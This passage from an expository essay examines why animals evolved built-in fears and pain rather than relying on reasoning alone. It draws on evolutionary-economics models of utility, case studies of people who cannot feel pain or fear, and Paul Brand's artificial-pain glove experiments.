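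Steep drops have been deadly in every generation and are easy to see, but the best way to avoid falling depends on the ground. This favours a built-in aversion without a fixed response. Poisonous foods vary from place to place, which favours learning. Reasoning is most useful for new or unusual dangers, when the animal knows enough about them. An animal might therefore be best off with all three.

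### Desires that outlast their reasons

The reliability argument assumes that a derived desire disappears when the belief behind it does. Stich (2016) gives a counterexample in *Why there might not be an evolutionary explanation for psychological altruism*. As a teenager, Tom wants to run every day because he believes it will get him into the US Olympic team. He eventually realises that he will never be fast enough, but he still wants to run every day for its own sake, so his instrumental desire has become a terminal one. Stich thinks this is probably common, unless the mind keeps a careful record of why it formed each desire and deletes the desire when the reason no longer holds.

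A desire to live might change in the same way. The reasoning gazelle might want to live for the sake of its calf, and still want to live after the calf has grown up and left. Derived desires could then be more dependable than Sober and Wilson supposed. But Tom is an invented example, and a psychological hedonist would say he runs because he expects to enjoy it. A desire may also need time to become independent of its reason, and a young animal has to survive until then.

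Garson describes another way a desire can last without inference. He proposes that people can have terminal desires for all sorts of things, including other people's welfare, but that these desires last only if they are associated with pleasure or relief from pain. The person doesn't have to believe in this association. Imagining the desire being fulfilled can be pleasant enough to sustain it, which is how a monk could desire sex all his life.

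Garson supports this with experiments by the neuroscientist Anthony Dickinson. In one, a rat drank sugar water, and the experimenters made it sick several hours later. The next time, the rat still went after sugar water, until it tasted the water and immediately felt sick. It then quickly stopped wanting it. The rat seems to have needed to feel the nausea before its desire changed. Dickinson concludes that pleasure and pain keep an animal's goals in line with the needs of its body.

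Bad arguments wouldn't weaken an aversion to heights that worked this way, but a change in feeling could. If drops stopped being frightening and backing away brought no relief, the aversion could fade even in an animal that fully understood the danger of falling. Garson points out that Sober and Wilson's argument can't easily be used against this arrangement. They could treat altruism and hedonism as requiring equal energy because both use the same machinery, whereas a different way of maintaining desires could need different machinery.

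Philosophers still disagree about how much feelings contribute to decisions. In *Human motives*, Carruthers (2024) defends a kind of hedonism that he thinks leaves room for genuine altruism. He argues in *Pleasure and Desire*, on The Brains Blog, that a desire enters directly into decisions through how good or bad something seems, rather than through the urge to act. If he is right, even the reasoning gazelle runs because the thought of leaving its calf alone feels bad, so it needs some feelings, though not a fear of lions.

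### Aversions came first

Sober and Wilson could treat their two kinds of parent as equally available to evolution because both need beliefs and desires. The fearful gazelle and the reasoning gazelle are not equally available, because simple ways of avoiding harm are ancient, while reasoning about one's own future takes abilities that most animals have never had. Piccinini and Schulz note that bacteria and many animals get by on automatic responses, which evolved before desires and are easier for evolution to produce. They conclude that we should explain helping behaviour as an automatic response by default, before considering self-interest or altruism. Animals' responses to danger probably evolved in a similar order, starting with reflexes, then aversions that guide learning, and finally reasoning.

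This suggests that people may have built-in aversions because their ancestors had them long before anyone could reason about death. Reasoning evolved in animals that already had these fears. For reasoning to replace fear, selection would have had to favour weaker fear at each step. But an animal with weaker fear would be better off only if its reasoning already protected it from the dangers it no longer feared. Fear could therefore persist even if a reasoner designed from scratch would do better without it.

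Fear could have come first and still be the better design, so its age alone doesn't settle the matter. Fears can weaken when they are no longer useful, as when lizards on safer islands become less wary within decades. If reasoning had made human fears redundant, selection should be weakening them too, at least where they waste time or energy. Their persistence is some evidence that they still help. But humans may not have reasoned well enough for long enough for selection to have this effect, and babies need protection before they can reason at all. Evolution can produce responses that fade with age, as a newborn's grasping reflex does within months, yet adults still panic when they can't breathe. Either the panic still helps adults, or no mutation that safely switches it off in adulthood has spread.

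Dangers that appeared after human ancestors could reason might provide a better test. If built-in aversions are best even for good reasoners, people should have evolved aversions to some of these dangers. Electrical outlets are much too recent for that, but people have used sharp blades for far longer and rarely have phobias of them. This fits the idea that people avoid newer dangers through learning and reasoning rather than evolved aversions. It is weak evidence, though, because cuts hurt, and pain may already make people careful enough.

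People who understand danger but lack pain or fear provide more direct evidence. If they come to more harm than others, human reasoning cannot fully replace pain and fear. But that wouldn't show that every reasoner needs built-in aversions. Human reasoning evolved in brains that already had pain and fear, and it may depend on them in ways that a different kind of reasoning would not.

A fair comparison would need some agents that reason without built-in aversions and others that have them, with neither design evolving from the other. No animals meet this condition. Crows, apes and octopuses may have evolved intelligence separately, but all inherited their simpler ancestors' ways of avoiding harm. Researchers could instead simulate agents, making both designs available from the start and varying how well the agents reason. If agents with aversions still did better among the best reasoners,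 the fact that aversions evolved first could not fully explain why animals have them. If they did better only among poor reasoners, human fears would look more like an inheritance from animals that had no alternative.

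## Since 2001: why evolution gave animals preferences for means as well as ends

Economists usually take people's preferences as given and study the choices that follow from them. Since the 1970s, a few have used evolutionary theory to ask where those preferences came from. Selection favours animals that leave more descendants, and food, sex and safety count only as means to that end. Animals might therefore have evolved to want only offspring, and to value food or safety only when they could see that it would help them have more offspring. The reasoning gazelle is much like this, since it wants only to raise its calf. Since 2001, several economists have argued that such an animal would often choose badly because it lacked information, however well it reasoned.

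### Too few offspring to learn from

An animal that cared only about offspring could try different ways of living and keep to whichever produced the most young. But each animal has only a few offspring, as Robson (2001) points out in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, so it would often misjudge which way was best.

*Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* (Robson and Robalino, 2025) gives an example with two options. Option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3. Option B reverses these probabilities. An animal tries each option once, then commits to the one that produced more offspring, or picks at random if they produced the same number. It will commit to B, the worse option, one time in three.

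An animal born with a preference for A will have 5/3 offspring on average. The experimenting animal will have 14/9, not counting those from its trials. The difference is only about 7%, but after ten generations the animals with the built-in preference would have about twice as many descendants. More trials improve the experimenting animal's choice slowly. An animal that tried each option three times would produce about nine offspring during its trials and still choose B about 21% of the time.

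Food is much easier to learn from because an animal eats so often. Robson describes an experiment in which great tits chose between two food sources without knowing which was better. The birds gave up some food early on to find out, and got within 5% of the highest total they could have expected. If an animal already likes the foods that tend to lead to offspring, it can use hundreds of meals as evidence instead of a handful of young.

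Economists use the term "utility function" for a rule that assigns a value to each outcome, which is close to what AI researchers call a reward function. In *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, Robson (2001) proved that with the right utility function, an animal could adapt quickly to unfamiliar options by following a simple rule, without any beliefs about probabilities. The utility function stands in for the experience of many ancestors. Robson compares it to the scores that the chess program Deep Blue gave to positions, which could come from a statistical analysis of many finished games.

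Offspring are an even worse guide to deadly dangers. A gazelle that grazes close to lions may not find out for months whether its calf will survive, and the gazelle can't learn from the outcome if a lion kills it first. A fear of lions, by contrast, affects the gazelle's behaviour straight away.

### A push towards the right action

Robson explained why an animal should care about something that happens more often than births. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, asked how much an animal should care about it when the animal has some information of its own but judges it imperfectly.

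In their model, an animal can accept or reject an option. It succeeds with probability *p* if it accepts and *q* if it rejects, where success might mean surviving long enough to reproduce. Both probabilities vary between occasions. The animal has a noisy impression of each and uses a single rule to turn these impressions into estimates. It gets a utility of 1 from success and 0 from failure. It also gets a utility of *y* from accepting, whatever the outcome. If *y* is 0, the animal cares only about success.

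Samuelson and Swinkels mostly discuss eating, but the option could equally be running away, in which case a positive *y* would be a built-in push towards running.

Let Δ be the true difference between the probabilities, *p* − *q*, and let δ be the animal's estimate of that difference. Accepting is the better choice when Δ is above 0, but the animal accepts when *y* + δ is above 0. Samuelson and Swinkels proved that the best value of *y* satisfies

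E[Δ | δ = −*y*] = 0

The left side is the average true difference on occasions when the animal, with its push included, is exactly undecided. The best push therefore makes the animal undecided only when the two options really are equally good on average. It follows that *y* = 0 is best only if E[Δ | δ = 0] = 0, which means that whenever the animal judges two options to be equal, they are equal on average. (The proof assumes that the average true difference never falls as the animal's estimate rises.)

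One of their examples fits a gazelle that can see exactly how good its escape route is but cannot tell how dangerous it would be to stay. Its chance of surviving if it runs, *p*, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Its chance if it stays, *q*, is always 1/3, but its impression of *q* is a random number between 0 and 1, unrelated to the true value.

Without a push, this gazelle runs whenever its chance of escape looks better than its impression of staying, and it survives half the time. It would do just as well if it ran every time without looking. When it is undecided, running gives it a 1/2 chance of survival on average and staying gives it 1/3, so it should run in cases that seem to it like a toss-up. More generally,

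E[Δ | δ = *t*] = 1/6 + *t*/2

This is 0 when *t* = −1/3, so the best push is *y* = 1/3. The gazelle then runs even when it thinks staying would improve its chances, as long as it thinks the improvement is less than 1/3. This raises its survival rate from 0.500 to about 0.525. If it knew *q*, it would run whenever *p* was above 1/3, and survive with probability 0.556. The push recovers a little less than half of what the gazelle loses by not knowing *q*.

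This gazelle overestimates how safe it is to stay, since its impressions average 1/2. But Samuelson and Swinkels also give an example of an animal that is right on average about both options and still benefits from a push, in that case away from one of them. A small push changes only close decisions, so the errors that matter are those the animal makes when it is nearly undecided.

A built-in preference should therefore make up for an animal's misjudgments, and the things it misjudges may not be the ones that matter most to its survival. Samuelson and Swinkels point out that an animal does not need to enjoy courtship if it enjoys sex and knows that courtship leads to it. Similarly, a gazelle that fears lions and knows they wait at a certain waterhole does not need a separate fear of the waterhole.

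The gazelle in the model's example already values survival for its own sake, since success gives it a utility of 1 and it wants nothing else. It still survives more often with a built-in push to run, so a terminal desire to survive does not make that push redundant.

### Why better beliefs are hard to inherit

Genes could in principle have given the gazelle a fixed belief that staying succeeds one time in three, rather than an urge to run. Stich thought a belief of this kind might keep a hedonistic parent caring for her child. Samuelson and Swinkels think selection can adjust tastes much more easily than it can install knowledge. If some animals like carrots slightly more than others do, those whose taste works out best will leave more descendants, however complicated the connection between carrots and health. To build in the knowledge behind that taste, genes would have to specify a brain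 that understood vitamin A, its effects on the body, and how those effects influence reproduction. They note that a fairly complete description of basic grammar, which people do seem to inherit in part, fits in a couple of dozen pages, while a summary of what is known about nutrition would take thousands.

A better general rule for forming beliefs wouldn't solve the problem either. Some rules make *y* = 0 the best value in the gazelle example. But if animals face many similar situations, each with a different value of *q*, any single rule will make *y* = 0 best for only one value of *q*. Samuelson and Swinkels admit that real animals don't use one rule for everything, but they think any animal's ways of forming beliefs must be coarse compared with the variety of situations it meets.

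### When an urge overrides judgement

The strength of the best push depends on how much the animal's judgement is worth. Suppose that

E[Δ | δ = *t*] = *a* + *bt*

Here *a* is how much better accepting really is, on average, when the animal thinks the options are equal, and *b* is how much the true difference rises when the animal's estimate rises by one unit. Setting the expression to 0 gives the best push, *y* = *a*/*b*. For the gazelle, *a* was 1/6 and *b* was 1/2.

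The less reliable an animal's beliefs are, the less they should influence its choice. If *a* is 0.1 and *b* is 0.5, the best push is 0.2, which a moderately strong belief can outweigh. If *b* falls to 0.1, the best push is 1. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so no belief about the chances of success could stop the animal from accepting.

Samuelson and Swinkels use this to explain blinking. People can delay a blink, but not for long, and they are unlikely ever to have reliable information that delaying it longer would be a good idea. Another of their examples is trying not to cough at a dinner party after water goes down the wrong way. The urge to breathe fits the same pattern, since a diver may have a good reason to resist it for a minute, but almost nobody has one to resist it for ten.

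An animal's judgement can also be better in some situations than in others, even for the same preference. A hunter may know a good deal about the dangers of a particular hunting trip, but he knows much less about whether he can safely pass up the meat in front of him, since several good years can still end in famine. Ideally, his desire for meat would be stronger when the meat was there and weaker when he was deciding whether to hunt. Samuelson and Swinkels give an example of two situations in which an option succeeds 9/16 of the time on average. In the first, its chance of success ranges from 1/8 to 1, and the best push is 1/8. In the second, the range is only 3/8 to 3/4, and the best push is 3/8. The second push is larger because an animal that thinks an option is a bad idea is more likely to be mistaken when the option's true value varies little.

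The same reasoning might explain why a climber can plan a route calmly at home but feel afraid at the edge. Conclusions climbers reach at home, with time to check the rope and the weather, may deserve more weight than what they tell themselves while looking down. But people would also feel more afraid at the edge if fear were simply a response to seeing a drop.

### Snakes and mushrooms

Many people stay afraid of a snake even after hearing that it is harmless, but few people are afraid of mushrooms. Both can kill, and both can be good to eat. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that the difference in fear comes from what a person can safely find out about each.

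One thought experiment compares a swamp full of venomous snakes with a poisonous mushroom. Each swamp crossing carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal bite, and anyone who isn't bitten notices nothing. The mushroom kills 2 in 1,000 people who eat it and makes the rest very ill. Eating the mushroom once is twice as dangerous as crossing the swamp once, but survivors never eat it again, so a person's total risk from it stays at 0.2%. Someone who crosses the swamp every day gets no warning and has about a 31% chance of dying within a year.

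People don't know in advance which swamps have snakes and which mushrooms are poisonous. If one in twenty of each is dangerous, a person who tries an unfamiliar mushroom has a 0.01% chance of dying from it, while a person who starts walking through an unfamiliar swamp every day has about a 1.5% chance of dying within the year. It would be best to let people experiment with mushrooms but keep them out of swamps.

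Samuelson and Swinkels conclude that evolution should make people fear dangers that they might underestimate and that could kill them before they discovered the mistake. It would also help if the fear persisted when people believed they were safe. A man would have about an 82% chance of surviving 200 crossings of a snake-infested swamp, and by then he might believe that it had no snakes.

The numbers are invented. Real snakes often give warning, since people can see them and many bites aren't fatal. The argument works better for dangers that produce fewer near misses.

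### Inherited and private information

In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, animals that misjudge their own evidence need built-in preferences. *Biology and the Arguments of Utility* (Rayo and Robson, 2012) reaches a similar result for individuals who reason perfectly, which suggests that bad reasoning is not the only reason to have such preferences.

They treat evolution as a principal and the individual as its agent, economists' terms for someone who delegates a decision and someone who makes it. Robson and Robalino's typical example is the owner and manager of a firm. The manager knows more about what is happening from day to day, so the owner leaves daily decisions to the manager and tries to set the right incentives. Similarly, evolution can choose what the individual wants but can't tell the individual anything. This is only a metaphor, since selection acts without a plan.

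In Rayo and Robson's model, *s* represents facts that have held long enough to shape the species, such as that fatty food provides energy, and *t* represents local facts that the individual knows, such as where the prey is today. How many offspring an action produces depends on a state of the world that *s* and *t* each partly reveal. Rayo and Robson ask what the individual would have to want to choose the best action given both.

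If the individual knows *s* as well as *t*, it needs only to want offspring, and built-in desires for food or safety would add nothing. Rayo and Robson think it is unrealistic to assume this much knowledge, because people are born ignorant of many facts that affect their reproduction. For example, they can't tell directly whether a partner's immune system is compatible with their own, though there is some evidence that compatible partners smell better to them.

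Alternatively, an individual's preferences could specify the right action for every possible *t*. The individual would then be an automaton with no use for reasoning. Rayo and Robson doubt that this is realistic either, since the list of actions would be immense.

That leaves an individual who doesn't know *s* and whose preferences don't change with *t*. Except in special cases, wanting only offspring is then not good enough. But Rayo and Robson prove that, under certain assumptions, the following utility function is:

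utility = offspring + α(*x*, *s*)

Here *x* is the action, and α is a correction that makes some actions more attractive and others less so. An individual that knows only *t* and maximises this utility will make the same choice as one that knows both *s* and *t* and wants only offspring. The correction makes up for all of the individual's ignorance, whereas the gazelle's push made up for less than half.

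Suppose that a gazelle must decide how far from a river to rest. If it is too close, a crocodile may catch it, and if it is too far away, it wastes energy walking back to drink. The loss grows with the square of its distance from the ideal spot. Inherited information points to a distance of *s* = 10 metres. The gazelle has seen no crocodiles today, and its own information points to *t* = 2 metres. The best distance is a weighted average,

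*x* = λ*s* + (1 − λ)*t*

where λ is the inherited share of the total precision. (Precision is 1 divided by the variance of the error.) If the two sources are equally precise, λ is 1/2 and the gazelle should rest 6 metres away. If the inherited information is three times as precise, λ is 3/4 and the best distance is 8 metres.

The gazelle doesn't need to know any of this. It will choose the right distance if its utility is its expected offspring minus

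[λ/(1 − λ)] × (*x* − *s*)²

This term is a built-in discomfort at being either nearer to the water or further from it than 10 metres. Its weight is 1 when the inherited information and the gazelle's own information are equally precise, and 3 when the inherited information is three times as precise. As the gazelle's own information improves, the weight shrinks towards 0, and a gazelle with perfect information would care only about offspring.

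Rayo and Robson illustrate this with a hike across Baffin Island, in the Canadian Arctic. Hikers worry more about polar bears than about rivers, even though rivers are the greater danger overall because hikers cross so many. Hikers rarely have a good reason to approach a polar bear, so their own opinion about a particular bear is much less reliable than the inherited information that large animals with fangs are dangerous. But they often have good reasons to cross a river, and they can judge for themselves whether it is too fast that day.

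The model might also explain why Cook and Mineka's monkeys learned to fear toy snakes from other monkeys but didn't learn to fear flowers. If an animal can't see what another knows, it has to judge by what the other does. The other's behaviour reflects both inherited information and its own private information, so the better the inherited information, the more the behaviour is worth copying. In Rayo and Robson's example, the observer should give the other's choice a weight of 2/3 when inherited and private information are equally precise, and 4/5 when inherited information is three times as precise. They present this as a sketch, and the monkey experiments were not designed to test it.

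In the abstract of a later version, Rayo and Robson (2013) wrote that the strength of a preference depends on how ignorant the individual is of an outcome's significance, and they rejected the common view that it is proportional to the outcome's contribution to fitness. The abstract of a talk on the same work at CREED, a research group in Amsterdam, is more cautious, calling the common view incomplete and saying that significance and ignorance both matter. This fits the mathematics better. In *y* = *a*/*b*, for instance, the push is stronger when the action's average value is higher and when the animal's information is poorer.

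### Objections to the models

Kevin Korb and Lachlan Brumley, who study the evolution of thinking with computer simulations, accept that built-in preferences fill the gap between what animals predict and what is true. But in *The Evolution of Utility, Or Why Is Sex Fun?* (2015), they accuse the economists of concluding that preferences have no particular connection with fitness. They reply that animals may systematically underestimate how good the best actions are and how bad the worst ones are. Preferences that fill this gap would then make good actions pleasant and bad ones unpleasant, as most people expect.

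The reply is sound, but the accusation is unfair to Samuelson and Swinkels. They wrote that actions with a high expected value will tend to have a high utility, and that a powerful urge to flee dangerous animals is therefore unsurprising.

Korb and Brumley also simulated simple agents that chose between two actions and passed their built-in push on to their offspring with small mutations. They propose that feelings evolved before prediction, and that prediction then could not separate pleasure from fitness. Consistent with this, in runs where the agents began by underestimating an action, the average push towards it reached 0.84 if prediction started to evolve 150 steps after the push did, and 0.63 if both evolved from the beginning. But Korb and Brumley kept each action's chance of success fixed throughout a run, so one action was always better and even an enormous push towards it did no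 harm. Samuelson and Swinkels had set this case aside as trivial, because their question arises only when the better action changes and the animal has some information about which one is better at the time.

Korb and Brumley also object that the animals in the 2006 model have no memory. An animal that remembers its meals can learn which foods made it ill, so it may need weaker built-in preferences about food. Memory helps less with snakes in a swamp, because an animal lives to remember only the safe crossings.

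The philosopher Jack Vromen raises other objections to Robson's work in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*. He argues that Robson gave no evidence that human ancestors faced choices like those in his models. He also thinks that Robson assumed much of the intelligence he should have explained. Robson's simple rule requires an animal to keep a running total of how two options have compared over a long period. An animal without the memory for this might repeat whatever satisfied it last time, and could keep switching between a good option and a bad one forever, even with the right utility function.

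Vromen himself, drawing on evolutionary psychology, suggests that people have many specialised mechanisms, each triggered by particular cues, in which feelings and beliefs are hard to separate. This counts against a neat division between fixed preferences and flexible reasoning. It counts less against the idea that animals inherit information they could not gather for themselves, since specialised mechanisms also carry such information, as in a rat's readiness to associate its sickness with a taste.

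A more general weakness is that the models contain no measurements of real animals. They show which preferences would be best under their assumptions, but natural selection may not have produced those preferences.

### Lacking knowledge and lacking reasoning power

Bad reasoning is only part of the reason an animal needs built-in fears, and a good enough reasoner might still need them. The gazelle that can see its escape route but not the danger of staying shows why. The table compares three such gazelles, which differ in what they believe about their chance of surviving if they stay. The true chance is 1/3.

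| What the gazelle believes about staying | Survival with no push | Survival with a push of 1/3 | Best push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts an impression that is pure noise | 0.500 | 0.525 | 1/3 |
| Realises it is noise and assumes a chance of 1/2 | 0.542 | 0.542 | 1/6 |
| Knows that the chance is 1/3 | 0.556 | 0.500 | 0 |

The gazelle that allows for error in its own impression reasons better than the one that trusts it, and survives more often without a push than the other does with one. But it still doesn't know how dangerous it is to stay, so it stays too often. A push of 1/6 would raise its survival rate to 0.556, the same as if it knew the danger. A push of 1/3, which suited the worse reasoner, is too strong and does as much harm as good.

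A push can only harm the gazelle that knows the truth. With a push of 1/3, it runs every time, even when its escape route is hopeless, and does no better than the most ignorant gazelle did without a push. A fear that helps an ignorant animal can therefore handicap a well-informed one.

Rayo and Robson's individual makes the same point in a purer form. It draws every correct conclusion from *t* and still needs a correction, because *s* is not part of its evidence. It could think about *t* for a thousand years without finding out what happened to its ancestors. Better reasoning removes the need for built-in preferences only if the missing knowledge arrives as well. (An agent that has the knowledge but can't plan far enough ahead to use it may need them for a different reason.)

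Individuals can acquire this kind of knowledge without inheriting it. People learn from one another which mushrooms and snakes are deadly, and a language model may learn a great deal of this from text. But the knowledge has to be accurate, and they have to learn it before making a fatal mistake. If everyone who describes a swamp has crossed it safely, their reports will make it sound safer than it is.

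People can also use their built-in fears as evidence. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that when a person's feelings and deliberate judgement disagree, the rational response is to ask how much weight the feelings deserve. Pregnant women often develop a distaste for certain foods, and researchers learned only recently that some of these foods contain toxins that can reach the fetus. A woman who knew nothing about the toxins would still have been right to take the distaste seriously. Other inherited preferences are out of date, such as the appetite that once helped people put on fat before winter, and a person who knows this has good reason to resist them.

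A reasoner that used its fears as evidence of danger would have to avoid counting them twice, once as evidence and again as a push to escape. But it could recover some of the information about danger that its ancestors' deaths had built into those fears, without knowing how they died. A reasoner with no built-in fears would have to get that information elsewhere.

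## Since 2006: people who understand danger but lack pain or fear

A few people have never felt pain, have lost it to disease, or hardly ever feel afraid, so they have to learn about danger in other ways. Many of them can reason about danger as well as anyone else. If reasoning could fully replace pain and fear, these people should come to little more harm than others do.

But each of these people lacks only one kind of built-in aversion. Someone who feels no pain can still be afraid of heights and will still gasp for air. So their lives can show how well reasoning replaces pain, or fear of predators and attackers, but not whether it could replace every built-in aversion at once.

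### Children who have never felt pain

Doctors in northern Pakistan knew a ten-year-old boy who walked on burning coals in street performances and felt no pain. He died around his fourteenth birthday after jumping off the roof of a house, before researchers could examine him. In *An SCN9A channelopathy causes congenital inability to experience pain*, Cox, Reimann and colleagues (2006) then studied six children aged 4 to 14, from three families in the same clan, who had never felt pain either.

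The children could feel touch and pressure and could tell hot food from cold, but they felt no pain. Each family had a different mutation in a gene called SCN9A, which carries the instructions for a channel that lets sodium into nerve cells. The nerve cells that respond to injury have many of these channels and probably need them to send signals. When Cox and colleagues put the mutated genes into human cells, the cells carried no more current than cells without the channel. Nobody had tested the DNA of the boy who died, but his mother carried one of the mutations, so he probably had the same condition.

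All six children had badly bitten their lips or tongues in their first four years, and two had lost the front third of the tongue. Most had also suffered broken bones or bone infections, which adults discovered only because a child was limping or had stopped using an arm or leg. *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain* describes burns, fractures and missing toes in three Bedouin sisters aged 15, 5 and 3.

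A toddler who cannot feel pain may bite through her tongue because she is too young to know what biting will do. Her injury shows that pain protects children before they can reason, but it doesn't show that adults need pain. Parents, teachers and doctors considered the older children in Pakistan normally intelligent. These children had learned which actions ought to hurt, and some pretended to be in pain after football tackles.

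The boy's death is harder to interpret. Pain from his last jump would have come too late to stop him, but pain from lower jumps might have made him more careful. Cox and colleagues believe that children like him fail to learn to avoid risks. But teenagers who feel pain also jump off roofs, and we can't tell from one death how much difference pain would have made.

### How adults get hurt

The reports cited here give no reliable figures for how long people with this condition live, and their evidence is mixed. Cox and colleagues mention no increase in early deaths in the families they studied, but their patients were still children. Al-Hroub, Al-Salahat and colleagues (2024), in a case report also titled *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain*, write that people with the condition can live longer if they get careful medical attention. *Functional confirmation that the R1488\* variant in SCN9A results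 in complete loss-of-function* describes a woman with three children who had felt no pain from fractures, appendicitis or childbirth. Doctors are more likely to write about patients with dramatic injuries than about people who stay well, so case reports may make the condition look more dangerous than it is.

The most detailed accounts of adults come from Paul Brand, a surgeon who treated leprosy patients in India and later in Carville, Louisiana. Leprosy destroys nerves near the skin, and Brand became convinced that patients lost their fingers and toes mainly because they could not feel themselves being injured. *The Gift Nobody Wants* (Brand and Yancey, 1993) describes these patients and several people who had never felt pain. The book is a memoir that argues for the value of pain, so its examples are not a fair sample.

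One of them was Jane, a student in Canada whose neurologist considered her very careful. When her car slid into a ditch, she tried to lift one of its wheels, heard a crack and lost strength. She drove to the hospital, where X-rays showed that she had broken her back. The bone healed badly and later cut through her spinal cord. She lived to just past twenty, which her neurologist called a "ripe old age" for someone with her condition, and died from a urinary infection whose warning signs she could not feel.

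Jane made at least one bad decision, but much of her trouble came from missing information. She could not treat an infection she had no reason to suspect, however well she reasoned. Pain also makes people shift their weight when they have stood too long, and someone without it would have to remember to do so all day.

Other patients had the information and ignored it. At a clinic in New Guinea, Brand watched a young man with a dislocated ankle tuck his crutches under his arm and run to get near the front of the queue. Running did so much damage that Brand had to amputate the man's leg below the knee. James, who had never felt pain and had already lost parts of both legs, rested the stumps on a hot car engine while he worked on it. Brand had repeatedly told patients like him to watch for such dangers.

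Even a little feeling can do a lot to prevent injury. Leprosy had left one patient, Pedro, with a single patch of feeling on his left palm, about the size of a small coin. He used it to test a cup of coffee before picking it up, and he had kept that hand free of damage for fifteen years.

Diabetes can also destroy the feeling in people's feet, usually after they have spent decades learning what pain means. John Davidson, who ran a large diabetes clinic in Atlanta, doubted Brand's claim that this loss caused most of the foot injuries he saw. But he hired a foot specialist and had every patient take off their shoes and socks at each visit. He found that 150 patients had undergone amputations in the previous year, mostly without the clinic knowing. Many patients had been walking on open sores without thinking to mention them. By finding sores earlier, the clinic soon halved amputations.

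Regular inspection therefore replaced some of what pain had done, but not all of it, partly because diabetes can reduce the blood supply that wounds need to heal. One reason it worked was that the clinic made inspection a rule, so patients didn't have to decide when a foot needed checking.

### Brand's artificial pain

Brand had already tried to replace pain with a machine that would give patients the information pain provides without the suffering. He had largely lost hope in the project by the end of 1972. Engineers at Louisiana State University built pressure sensors smaller than shirt buttons, and the team fitted them into a glove and a sock. At first the sensors controlled a device like a hearing aid, which hummed under normal pressure, buzzed at slight danger and made a piercing sound at serious danger.

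Patients often ignored the alarm. A man turning a screwdriver too hard would hear the piercing sound, decide the glove was giving another false signal, and carry on. Flashing lights worked no better. Brand and the engineers concluded that a warning would protect people only if it was unpleasant.

The patients had some reason to distrust the glove, though. Short circuits caused false alarms, and even working sensors could not be accurate because each had a fixed threshold. Ordinary pressure can injure a foot when repeated over thousands of steps, and inflamed skin needs protection from much lighter pressure than healthy skin does. Unlike nerves, Brand's sensors did not become more sensitive after an injury. Patients might have paid more attention to a quiet warning if it had usually been right.

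But by Nesse's smoke detector principle, even a good alarm should often go off when nothing is wrong. Someone who judges each warning may learn that most are false and begin to ignore them. Pain is harder to ignore because it is unpleasant even when the person doubts that anything is wrong.

The team next used a coil that gave a painful but harmless electric shock. They taped it to the armpit because leprosy usually spares the warmer parts of the body. Some volunteers dropped out, and those who stayed tended to resent the shocks as punishment for breaking a rule.

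Brand realised that the project would fail, and that "any system that allowed our patients freedom of choice was doomed", while watching Charles, one of his most conscientious volunteers, work on a motorcycle. Charles pulled hard on a wrench to loosen a rusted bolt, and the glove gave him a shock. He stopped, thought about it, reached under his arm and disconnected a wire. Then he forced the bolt loose and reconnected the wire.

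The project had taken five years and more than a million dollars. Its equipment was impractical, since each sensor cost about $450 and a set lasted only a week or two in normal use. Brand thought the more basic problem was that patients could turn the system off.

Charles may have made a sensible choice that day, because one hard pull on a wrench might not have hurt his hand. But he could have reasoned the same way about every later bolt, and a thousand pulls might ruin his hand even if each did almost no harm. Daily crossings of the snake-infested swamp carry the same kind of cumulative risk. This supports the argument that a built-in aversion is more dependable than a derived desire, and suggests that the aversion should also be hard to switch off.

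People who have always felt pain also block it when they can. Brand describes a professional basketball player, Bob Gross, whose team asked him to play on a badly injured ankle. The team doctor numbed the foot with injections. During the game a bone in the ankle broke with a loud snap, and Gross ran up and down the court twice more before he collapsed. He had a lifetime's experience of pain, but it did not protect him once the injections had numbed his foot, although he was also under pressure from his team to play.

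### Patient S.M.

Pain usually begins once damage is under way, while fear can keep a person away from danger altogether. Researchers have spent years studying a woman known as S.M. who lacks a working amygdala, a small structure on each side of the brain that contributes to responses to threats. A rare genetic disorder called Urbach-Wiethe disease destroyed hers. According to The Scientist's *Scaring Those Who Have No Fear*, she had not reported feeling fear since childhood.

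*The human amygdala and the induction and experience of fear* (2011) describes how Justin Feinstein and colleagues tried to frighten her with live snakes and spiders, a haunted house and disturbing films. She never showed fear, and never reported more than a minimal amount of it. In the pet shop where she saw the snakes, she kept asking to touch the larger ones even after an employee warned her that they could bite.

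Outside the laboratory, people have threatened her with a knife and with a gun, and she nearly died in an act of domestic violence. She says that after a man held a knife to her throat near a park, she went that way again the next day. A lack of fear may have made it harder for her to keep away from such people, but she also lived in a high-crime area, where people with healthy brains get attacked too. She had nonetheless reached her forties.

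S.M. has other difficulties besides a lack of fear. *(Why) Do You Like Scary Movies?*, a review of research on horror films, notes that her intelligence and language are normal but that she has trouble recognising fear in other people's faces and learning to fear something that comes before an unpleasant event. Someone with these difficulties might miss signs that a stranger is dangerous, or fail to learn from a bad experience, whether or not she felt afraid at the time.

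Some people with amygdala damage differ from her. *Evidence for mirror systems in emotions* reports that about half of those studied recognise fear normally, and that one patient expressed a normal range of emotions. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux told *Nature* in 2013 that there is plenty of evidence that the amygdala contributes to the body's responses to threats, but very little that it produces the conscious feeling of fear.

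Feinstein and colleagues then found that inhaling carbon dioxide did frighten S.M. They asked her and twins with similar brain damage to take one breath of air containing 35% carbon dioxide, which is harmless in a single breath but can make people feel that they are suffocating. *Fear and panic in humans with bilateral amygdala damage* (2013) reports that all three women had panic attacks. University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal threats* (2013) describes them gasping and trying to tear off their masks. Feinstein said that they had been "scared for their lives", and the women said afterwards that the feeling was completely new to them.

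The researchers had expected the women not to panic, because one of them, John Wemmie, had shown that in mice the amygdala itself detects carbon dioxide and produces fear. The women's panic must have depended on other parts of the brain. Feinstein suggested the brainstem and the insular cortex, which helps people sense the state of their bodies.

The result fits the idea that evolution produced separate aversions to separate dangers, since damage that removed the women's fear of snakes left their alarm about suffocation working. It also makes it less likely that S.M. behaved as she did because she could not feel any fear. She panicked when she seemed unable to breathe, but whatever caused that panic did not make her back away from a snake that could bite.

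### Whether intelligence creates a new danger

The injuries of people who cannot feel pain suggest that reasoning is often an inadequate replacement for built-in aversions. Nicholas Humphrey and C. A. Soper, who write on human evolution, have argued that reasoning can also be a danger in itself. In their view, an animal that understands death can see it as a way to end suffering, so human intelligence created a risk of suicide that other animals may not face.

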